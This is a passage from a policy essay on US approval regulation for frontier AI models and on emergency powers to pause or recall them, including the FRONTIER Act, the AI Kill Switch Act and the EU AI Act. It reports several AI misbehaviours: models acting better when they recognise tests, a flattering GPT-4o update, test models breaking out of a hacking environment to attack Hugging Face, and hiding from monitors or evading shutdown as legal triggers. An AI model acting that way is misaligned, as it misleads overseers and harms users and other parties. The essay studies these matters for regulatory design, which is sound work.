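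The calculation also needs probabilities that nobody has. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected benefits exceed the expected harm only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 200. If the evidence cannot distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 50, the board can defend either approving or rejecting the model. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. The problem may be worse for AI, because some of the possible events are hard even to imagine. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the harshest rule whenever someone can describe a horrifying scenario.

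A board could instead ask how much danger a model adds to what is already available. This is easier to measure, and CAISI's draft guidance covers a version of this question. If three similar models are on the market, blocking a fourth achieves little. But each new model could pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, until the board had approved one far more dangerous than any it would have accepted at the start.

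The choice of standard has become more urgent because the executive branch is already holding models back. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Without stated criteria, a developer cannot know what evidence would change the decision.

### The conditions Carpenter and Ezell set

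Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and he and Ezell treat the agency's success as the product of particular circumstances. They list six conditions that make approval regulation work for medicines:

1. The regulator can identify the product. For drugs, it is usually a molecule.
2. The regulator can identify the companies that make it.
3. Tests exist that can identify and measure the risks.
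4. The regulator can see whether the tests have taken place.
5. The regulator can see when someone is developing or selling a product.
6. The industry and the institutions around it make all this manageable.

AI probably does best on the second. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers, far fewer than there are drug companies. Carpenter and Ezell thought the rising cost of training could keep the number small, although more efficient methods could let others in. Many more companies build products on top of these models. They may also make important safety decisions, such as how to monitor users, without having the original developer's technical information.

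A regulator could also partly observe development. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so data centres and cloud companies could report it. These reports would miss some later modifications and would not cover foreign developers without some cooperation from their governments.

AI testing is harder to observe than drug testing. A drug trial involves hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians, whereas an AI developer can test a model entirely within its own offices and may never write down an awkward result. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing testing once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Continuous oversight can also need a large staff. In banking, American government agencies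 employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

Medicine also has supporting institutions that AI mostly lacks. A drug company depends on doctors and insurers, and patients can sue it, while an AI developer can reach millions of people directly through a website.

AI most clearly fails the third condition. Drug reviewers know that many compounds damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how it usually progresses. There is no comparable list of early signs for an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell consider this gap and the difficulty of enforcing the rules perhaps the most important obstacles. They leave open the possibility of approval, since the conditions could develop, as they did for drugs over most of a century.

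### Salvador's five stages

Salvador is more optimistic and bases the design mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. Building a plane resembles building a frontier model in some useful ways. In both cases, a company settles on a design, spends heavily to produce one testable example, tests it and then puts it into service. Salvador places the hypothetical regulator, a Federal AI Administration, in the Energy Department but says the design would work in another agency.

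In the first stage, *ideation*, the developer tells the regulator how much computing power it plans to use. Most projects fall below 10^26 operations and do not have to go through the later stages, though the regulator can make exceptions for smaller models with unusual designs.

The second stage comes *before training*. The developer describes the model, its training data and its intended users, and sets out a timetable. It must also predict how well the model will perform at several points during training. These predictions determine how much security the data centre needs. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because overestimating performance means paying for unnecessary precautions and underestimating it may mean having to stop halfway. A board of officials and outside experts checks the application before the regulator authorises training.

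*Training* is the third stage. The developer tests saved copies of the model along the way and compares the results with its predictions. If a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through, the board can order a pause. To prepare for the final tests, the regulator lists every requirement the model must meet, and the developer proposes an experiment for each. Doing this during the months of training should shorten the wait afterwards.

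In the next stage, which Salvador calls *compliance showing and finding*, the developer runs the experiments and argues that they meet the requirements. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and can add its own. Salvador suggests keeping the sample secret so the developer cannot prepare for it. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating how the developer may offer it, and any other deployment is illegal.

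The final stage, *post-deployment*, continues for as long as the model is in use. The developer reports incidents and works with the regulator to retest the model as new techniques appear. Inspectors visit, and the regulator can fine the developer or suspend the certificate.

The design is specific about procedure but omits the list of requirements, which a developer would most need to know. Salvador acknowledges this, and two of the three most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluation methods and to specify when a model is ready for release. The third is to track computing power better. Before an approval system begins, Salvador also wants protection for whistleblowers, secure handling of companies' information, less regulatory delay, and research on whether computing power is the right filter. The three remaining recommendations, which apply to any form of AI regulation, are to cover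 the whole life of a model, to consider including at least one point where the developer needs permission, and to consider comparing capabilities with predictions during training.

Aviation's good safety record is a large part of Salvador's case, but the FAA's requirements came from decades of flights and crash investigations. One rule requires a twin-engine aircraft to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent at a certain point after take-off. Engineers know why that number matters and how to measure it. Nobody can yet write an equivalent rule for a model that might deceive its operators.

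### What the bills would require

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published the fullest early attempt at a statute in April 2024. Its *Model Legislation* would have required permits for advanced AI, monitored the hardware, changed the rules on civil liability, set up a dedicated agency and given the government emergency powers. Neil Chilson, already a critic of AI licensing, objected that the emergency powers could last six months. Green-Lowe, the group's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months without the President's approval. The group published a revised bill in April 2025.

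Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on December 19, 2024, too late for that Congress to pass it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation for developers to use before deployment, and then reviewed the models. The review would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. This narrow scope would have made the office's job manageable, but it left out other ways a model might escape its developer's control.

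Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. The Energy Department would test models above the same threshold for a wide range of problems, including loss of control, deception, threats to infrastructure and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. Loss of control would include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could cover ordinary errors.

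Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over a model's code, training data and weights if the department asked. Anyone who refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The duty to take part could begin when a developer took steps to start training, well before it had a model to deploy.

However, the bill would not let the department block a model's release because it performed badly in testing. The department would give the developer a report identifying the risks and recommend precautions, but a developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this is compulsory testing with a heavy penalty, not approval regulation. The bill looks like a first step towards approval because the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations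 on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation would make developers submit models to CAISI for evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, but it allowed the government to object. The deadline would matter a great deal because CAISI is small and might miss it.

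State laws generally do not require prior approval. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American states and foreign governments are moving towards a common approach in which developers adopt and publish their own safety frameworks. A federal approval system would therefore depart considerably from the rules that companies now follow.

### One model, an update and a new use

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in March as a general assistant. In April, the company trains the model further on scientific papers, which makes it better at biology. In May, a biotechnology firm connects the improved model to laboratory equipment so that it can plan and run experiments. The designs treat these three events differently. The table includes a licensing proposal by ControlAI, a campaign group, because the proposal has an explicit rule for updates.

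| Design | March: first release | April: biology update | May: laboratory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador | Approval before training and again before release | Notice to the regulator and perhaps repeat tests | Depends on the deployment card |
| Preserving American Dominance Act | Evaluation and government review | Possibly a new review | No separate approval for the use |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Allowed if the developer takes part in testing | No new permission, but continued cooperation | No separate approval for the use |
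| ControlAI | Licence | Automatic approval only without a significant gain in capability | Approval from the relevant sector's regulator |
| Licence for the developer | Allowed under the company's licence | No new permission | No new permission |

The April update is a problem for almost every design. Salvador would let a model stay in service while the regulator repeated some tests, but wrote that rule for changes that fix safety problems, so it would poorly suit an update meant to add scientific skill. Under the Preserving American Dominance Act, anyone who fine-tunes a covered model counts as a developer, so the company might need another evaluation, but the definitions leave unclear whether the new version is a new model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts a person who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer but does not define "substantially".

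ControlAI's rule is the most sensible in principle because it depends on whether the new version of a model can do more than the old one, but someone has to test the new version to find out. If the developer decides for itself that the change is minor, the board may never see the updates that matter most.

Aviation had this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and many pilots did not know about it. The software contributed to the two crashes that killed 346 people in total and led to the aircraft's grounding. A formal process for reviewing changes existed, but the software received too little attention in it.

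In May, the developer has changed nothing. The biotechnology firm's use of the model resembles off-label prescribing, but without a doctor. Under Salvador's design, the result would depend on how precisely the regulator had written the deployment card. A card that allowed general access for business customers would cover the laboratory, while one that excluded the control of physical equipment would not. ControlAI would leave the question to the sector's regulator, which works only if one exists and has the right powers.

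### How far a model resembles a drug

A drug has a stated use, and the company designs its trials around that use. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, so a board could not judge whether it works for its intended purpose. The board would have to choose a few dangerous uses to test and accept that people would find others. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has never reviewed, so this limitation does not make approval pointless. But the public would learn much less from the approval of a model than from the approval of a drug.

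Drug trials also have measurable end points, such as the number of heart attacks in each group of patients. No one can run a trial in which people try to cause an epidemic, so evaluators of AI models use substitutes, such as how well a model answers questions about virology. These resemble the surrogate end points in drug trials, but drug researchers can often check a surrogate against what later happens to patients. Evaluators can't do this for the worst AI risks, because those harms have not occurred.

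Even with a good measurement, a test may have too few cases to rule out rare failures. If a test of *n* independent cases finds no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients without a case of liver failure therefore puts the risk below about 1 in 1,000. If a developer ran a million test prompts and found no failures, the limit would be about 3 in a million, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day at a billion daily requests. The limit also holds only if real requests resemble the test prompts, and people who want to misuse a model will search for requests that do not.

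The third comparison, stable composition, is more favourable to AI than it first appears. A file of weights does not degrade, and every copy can be identical. A regulator with access to the company's servers could check that the file there matches the approved one by comparing short digital fingerprints of the two. But everything around the file varies, including the filters, instructions, tools and customer's software. An approval that covered only the weights would omit much of what determines the model's behaviour.

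Unlike a bad drug, which mainly harms the people who take it, an AI model can help one user harm thousands of others. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug, but nobody can retrieve model weights that have spread across the internet. These differences make the FDA's methods harder to copy, but they also strengthen the argument for acting before release.

### How well tests predict behaviour after release

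Pre-release tests are better at finding dangerous abilities than at ruling them out. Completing a difficult cyberattack in a realistic test shows that a model has the ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or given it the right tools. A board could therefore refuse approval with some confidence when a test finds a dangerous ability. It would have weaker grounds for granting approval when a test finds none, which is the result a developer needs in an approval system.

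Carpenter and Ezell described several weaknesses in the testing of AI models in 2024. Test questions can leak into training data, so that a model has already seen the answers. Testers tend to miss dangers that no one has thought of, just as financial regulators' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach models to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

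Evidence for that last concern has since grown. Experiments in 2025 showed that leading models could distinguish test material from ordinary conversations much better than chance, though not as well as people could. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that they had tried to train two models not to break rules covertly. One model's covert behaviour fell from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent. But the models also became more likely to remark that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

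A simpler failure had occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged some of their bad ideas. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a limited trial with users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later. A government board using the same tests would probably have approved the update too, even though no deception was involved.

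The International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder. One reason was that models more often recognised when they were being tested, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Tests still find many faults, which developers correct. But the evidence doesn't support treating a pass as proof of safety, which a strict approval standard would have to do. A board would do better to combine tests with limits on access, strong security and close monitoring after release, to limit the damage when test results are wrong.

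### Whether approval would create the missing science

Supporters reasonably reply that drug testing was also poor before the law demanded evidence. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, the early drug industry was largely opaque, and the FDA's requirements made companies invest in research and documentation, which over time produced a field of expertise. AI companies have similar reasons to disclose little, so waiting for the science to mature before requiring approval could mean waiting indefinitely. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats the agency as a source of lessons rather than a plan to copy.

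The history supports this only in part. Before the 1937 poisonings, the company had checked its liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. An American Medical Association laboratory identified the poison soon after the deaths began. The science existed, and the law required companies to use it. Carpenter and Ezell trace the FDA's phased trials partly to the work of researchers at the National Cancer Institute. The agency standardised and spread methods that scientists had often developed elsewhere. A board could quickly do the same for the better AI tests, but a legal requirement cannot guarantee that anyone will discover how to detect a deceptive model.

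At present, a developer that invents a more revealing test may only create bad publicity for itself. Under prior approval, it could not release a model without convincing evidence, so better tests would be very useful to it. The developer would still prefer tests that its own model could pass, so the board would need expert staff who could recognise weak ones. The board would also need funding that did not come mainly from the companies. AI Now objects that the FDA's fee system makes the agency account regularly to the firms it reviews, and with only about five frontier developers, each would have far more influence over the board than a typical drug company has over the FDA.

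Congress could start with compulsory testing and add a veto later, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill seems to envisage. Drug regulation developed roughly this way, from a 1906 law that let the government act only against products already on sale to the full approval system of 1962. Carpenter and Ezell see value in learning from lighter rules, but they also recognise the danger. The country recovered from the two disasters that led to stronger drug laws, but it might not recover from the worst AI accidents. Until Congress added the veto, the government could also discover that a model was dangerous and have no power under the testing law to stop its release.

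## Pausing or recalling an AI model

An order to pause or recall an AI model could require its developer to stop training the model, stop using it internally, delay its release, restrict access to it, withdraw it after release, or do several of these. Delaying a release is easy because the developer only has to wait. Withdrawing a model can take a day or be impossible, depending on who has copies of it.

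### Stopping a training run

A training run is a program that runs on thousands of chips at once. An engineer can stop it by cancelling the job. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so only the work done since the last checkpoint is lost, and the run can resume from there. The data centre's operator, often a cloud company, could also stop the run by cutting off the chips. A regulator can't do either itself, so it has to order one of the companies to stop the run.

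After a training run is paused, its checkpoints remain on disk. Near the end of a run, the latest one may be almost as capable as the finished model, so if the order covered only training, the company's staff could still use it. Pausing is also expensive. If a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, although the developer could usually use them for another model.

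A model can act on other computers during some training and testing. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models was unreleased, Roll Call reported, so a power to pause or recall models that began at release would not have covered it.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both then resumed, so a short pause need not ruin a project.

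The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, which may be long after the model starts to misbehave. Halting the model's output doesn't undo what it has already done, such as copying files to another computer. The figure also comes from a company stopping its own jobs on its own systems. It is good evidence that a willing developer can obey an order quickly, but a regulator would still need a way to check that an unwilling one had complied.

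### Stopping internal use

To stop internal use, the developer withdraws its staff's access to the model, shuts down any agents running on it, and removes it from the company's own software. A regulator would have trouble checking compliance from outside, as it would with approval before internal use.

Developers also depend on their newest models to write code and monitor other models, so a badly drafted order could shut down both a model and the one monitoring it. An order limited to particular uses would avoid this, but to write one, the regulator would have to know in some detail how the company works.

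### Delaying release and restricting access

If a board delays a release, the developer keeps the model off its public service and does not publish the weights. No customer depends on the model yet, so in this respect a delay resembles the FDA's hold on a trial that has not started. The developer loses sales, and a competitor may release a similar model first. A delay also does not remove the risks that come from theft of the model or from the developer's internal use of it.

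Restricting access leaves the model running for some people or purposes. The developer can block accounts, limit how quickly the model answers, filter requests on certain subjects or disable tools such as web browsing. This works only if the developer can tell permitted users and uses from forbidden ones. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Filters have a similar weakness, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning to poison people can ask the same question.

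### Recalling a model from the developer's own computers

Recall is simplest when the model runs only on its developer's computers. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 was, in the FDA's terms, a voluntary recall. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday concluded that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

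OpenAI can now halt a job in 35 seconds, but replacing the model took much longer because the company needed an earlier version that worked and had to move an enormous number of users to it without interrupting the service. In a more dangerous case, it could have switched the model off first and found a replacement later. A board could require developers to keep an older version ready so that they would be less reluctant to withdraw a new one.

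### A model hosted by several cloud firms

Many developers also sell their models through other companies' data centres. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If such a model is recalled, every host has to stop running it, and customers who built products on it have to find a substitute.

The developer's contracts may let it demand this, but the cloud firms control the machines, so an order should bind the hosts as well as the developer. The board would also need a current list of hosts, much as a drug recall depends on distribution records. If a foreign host is missing from the list or refuses to comply, the model stays in use.

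### An open-weight model that people have copied

A developer that cannot recall downloaded weights can still ask other websites to take down their copies. Meta did this in 2023, after someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model it had offered only to approved researchers. Even so, copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks.

A regulator could still reduce how many people use the model. Large models need expensive hardware. If a model has 700 billion parameters and each takes one byte, the weights alone fill 700 gigabytes of memory, which requires nine chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would rent those chips from a cloud company, which could refuse to run the model. Businesses could remove it from their products. But users can compress the weights, with some loss of quality, and a well-funded criminal group or foreign government can buy its own chips.

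Recalling an open-weight model mostly limits casual use. If the danger comes from a few determined people, the government has to act before the developer publishes the weights. An emergency power is hard to use that early, because the strongest evidence of danger may come from what people do with the model after release. Theft creates the same problem for a model that its developer meant to keep on its own servers.

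### A model that hospitals or utilities depend on

Shutting down an AI model immediately could harm people who had nothing to do with the original danger. For example, a hospital might use the model to summarise patients' records, and a power company might use the same one to schedule repairs. Switching to another model may not be safe either, since the hospital will have checked its software with the old one and the replacement may make different mistakes.

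Drug law has dealt with a similar problem. The Secretary gave patients 90 days to move off phenformin, and the 2018 law on controlled substances forbids a recall that would endanger health more than leaving the drug in use. A board could let named hospitals keep a model for a time under closer monitoring while cutting off everyone else. This would suit a model that gives dangerous advice to malicious users, but it would be much riskier with a model that was escaping its developer's control, because the hospitals' copies could be escaping control too.

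### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds and verifiers

Two bills introduced in the House in July 2026 would give a cabinet secretary emergency powers over AI models. Obernolte sponsored the broader one, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, it grew out of a nearly 300-page discussion draft he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later training by the same developer. It groups the developers of these models by size, based on the sum of each developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

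- **All frontier developers** would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor to check that they followed it.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an independent verifier licensed by the government to judge whether their safety measures were good enough.

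A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and could raise these thresholds, but not lower them. This limit is strange because more efficient training would be a reason to lower the computing threshold. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the official's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test developers' safety measures. Its work would cover internal use as well as released models. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. If the verifier concluded that a model had inadequate safeguards and posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within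 72 hours.

The Secretary could also act without a referral, and the emergency power covers frontier developers of every size. This matters for a small company that trains one very powerful model, because it would have no licensed verifier to report a danger. Even the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take clients, but the bill sets no such delay for emergency orders.

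### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
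- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form in sources other than general-purpose models.

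If a model stole $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but the Secretary might not be able to treat the thefts as one incident, as the single-incident rule requires. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, also points out that the emergency power applies only to risks of this size, so a smaller escape would lead to a report instead.

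### The emergency order in section 8

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply in full or only to certain people, purposes or methods of access, and it could let the developer continue if it used specified safeguards. This power therefore covers all five forms of pause and recall, although the bill does not call it "recall".

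The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the danger existed. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explained in writing that there was no time. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The department would have to provide its evidence and show that the evidence was adequate, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

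A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, with a written explanation of the facts and reasons, before the provisional one ended. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed each time the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. The bill sets no limit on renewals, so a model could stay off the market indefinitely. The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

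No court could review a provisional order before the final order was issued, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. After the final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to handle the case quickly and could overturn the order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

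Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. A person who did so wilfully could also face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison. Those penalties could exceed the cost of idle chips in the example above. The Secretary would have to send every order to congressional committees within three days, but would only have to publish final ones.

An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. This would probably include a cloud company hosting the model for the developer. The order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by retraining and renaming the model. But it would not bind someone running a downloaded copy independently of the developer.

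Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would replace improvised methods like the export controls of June 2026, but an administration could try to avoid it by giving a different reason for its order.

### Trahan's November revisions

Trahan released a revised version in November. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk managers, the changes would create an Office of AI Security, add civil penalties for near misses, guarantee verifiers access inside the companies, and require developers to report more incidents, including those involving critical infrastructure or deception by a model. The changes the post summarizes would not alter the emergency order itself, but they would give the Secretary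 more of the information needed to issue one.

The revisions also changed the bill's approach to the states. The July version would have stopped them from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, while the revised bill would set a federal minimum. This could affect California, whose officials recommended that same month that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The governor-elect plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

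### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives a few days after the attack on Hugging Face became public. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The requirement would apply at all times, so companies would have to build these controls before an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules.

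The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident". The term includes:

- interference by anyone or anything with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
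- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have already occurred. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more preventive than the bill's text. But most of the incidents the Act covers need not hurt anyone. Read literally, the definition would include an agent that ignored an instruction and tidied the wrong folder, because the agent was pursuing an unintended goal. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so DHS could hardly shut down a major model for that, but the definition still gives the department a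 great deal of discretion.

The bill covers systems built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. This could currently be close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. But as chips improve and prices fall, developers could train larger models without reaching the $100 million threshold. CISA would have to update the definitions every year, which should help.

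The bill would also cover a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year and offered the technology to others. A new model would have earned nothing that year, so the company could argue that the law did not cover it yet. An unreleased model would be even harder to include. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although DHS could argue that this exclusion ends when a model breaks out of the test. As drafted, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model and began in a test. CISA could close some of these gaps through its rules, but Congress would do better to close them in the statute.

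The AI Kill Switch Act is more careful than the FRONTIER Act about hospitals and utilities that depend on an AI model. CISA would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also consider requiring a series of responses, from slowing the model down to moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. After an order, the company would notify users, preserve the weights and activity records for investigators, and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then verify.

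The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order, which is a serious omission for an emergency power.

Roll Call reported that Brad Carson of ARI called the bill a "commonsense safeguard" and that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill this year because advanced models whose weights were not public were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A developer could, in principle, still switch off the models he cited.

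### The SAFE AI Act outline and Anthropic's draft

The SAFE AI Act is an outline, not yet a bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia released it on November 19 and asked for comments. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and outside checks on companies' work. It would also include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger protections.

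Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. This is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but a judge in Washington would make the decision. A developer would get an independent hearing before losing its model, though the process would be somewhat slower. Judges can act within hours when they have to, so the delay might depend more on how long the government needed to prepare its evidence.

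### How the powers compare, and the European version

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. As the Act defines these terms for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting the system back from those who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it.

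| | FRONTIER Act, July version | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act, as announced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion | A covered incident, such as loss of control | "Serious and immediate danger" | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Not yet clear | European Commission |
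| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No stated limit | Not yet clear | No stated limit |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | Civil penalties of unstated size | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Appeal | Departmental hearing, then federal court after a final order | Request to DHS, and review by a federal appeals court | "Due process", without details | EU courts |

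The Commission can act if a provider has broken the Act's rules, or if an evaluation has raised serious concerns about a risk to the EU as a whole, without finding that a disaster is imminent. But the process is designed for ordinary regulation. The Commission can first demand documents, test the model and discuss remedies with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead of ordering a pause or recall. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting, but it can move faster in urgent cases.

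The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. Civil penalties under the FRONTIER Act would reach a similar sum after about five months of daily violations. Large developers therefore have good reason to comply with both laws.

The European Commission's power is weaker before a model is released. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may be unable to stop a training run or purely internal use. The Commission can also remove a model only from the EU market, so a developer could block European customers and keep serving everyone else. Like an American board, it would have trouble recalling a model whose weights had already been copied.

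### Vague triggers

Bureau of AI objects that the terms "emergency" in California's proposal and "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act depend on judgement, not measurement, so an official would have to decide under pressure what they meant. Neither proposal is finished, so lawmakers could still define the terms.

The FRONTIER Act sets numerical thresholds for how severe a harm must be, but not for how likely it must be. One official might act on a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths and another might wait for a 20 percent chance, and both could call the risk "foreseeable and material". The bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk could count as imminent years before anyone gets hurt.

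Older emergency laws are also vague. The drug statute refers only to an "imminent hazard", and Judge Corcoran gave those words a workable meaning in the phenformin case. Past practice would offer less guidance for AI models, though, because the Secretary had estimates of how many patients were dying each month, while an official deciding about a model might have a troubling test result and no record of harm.

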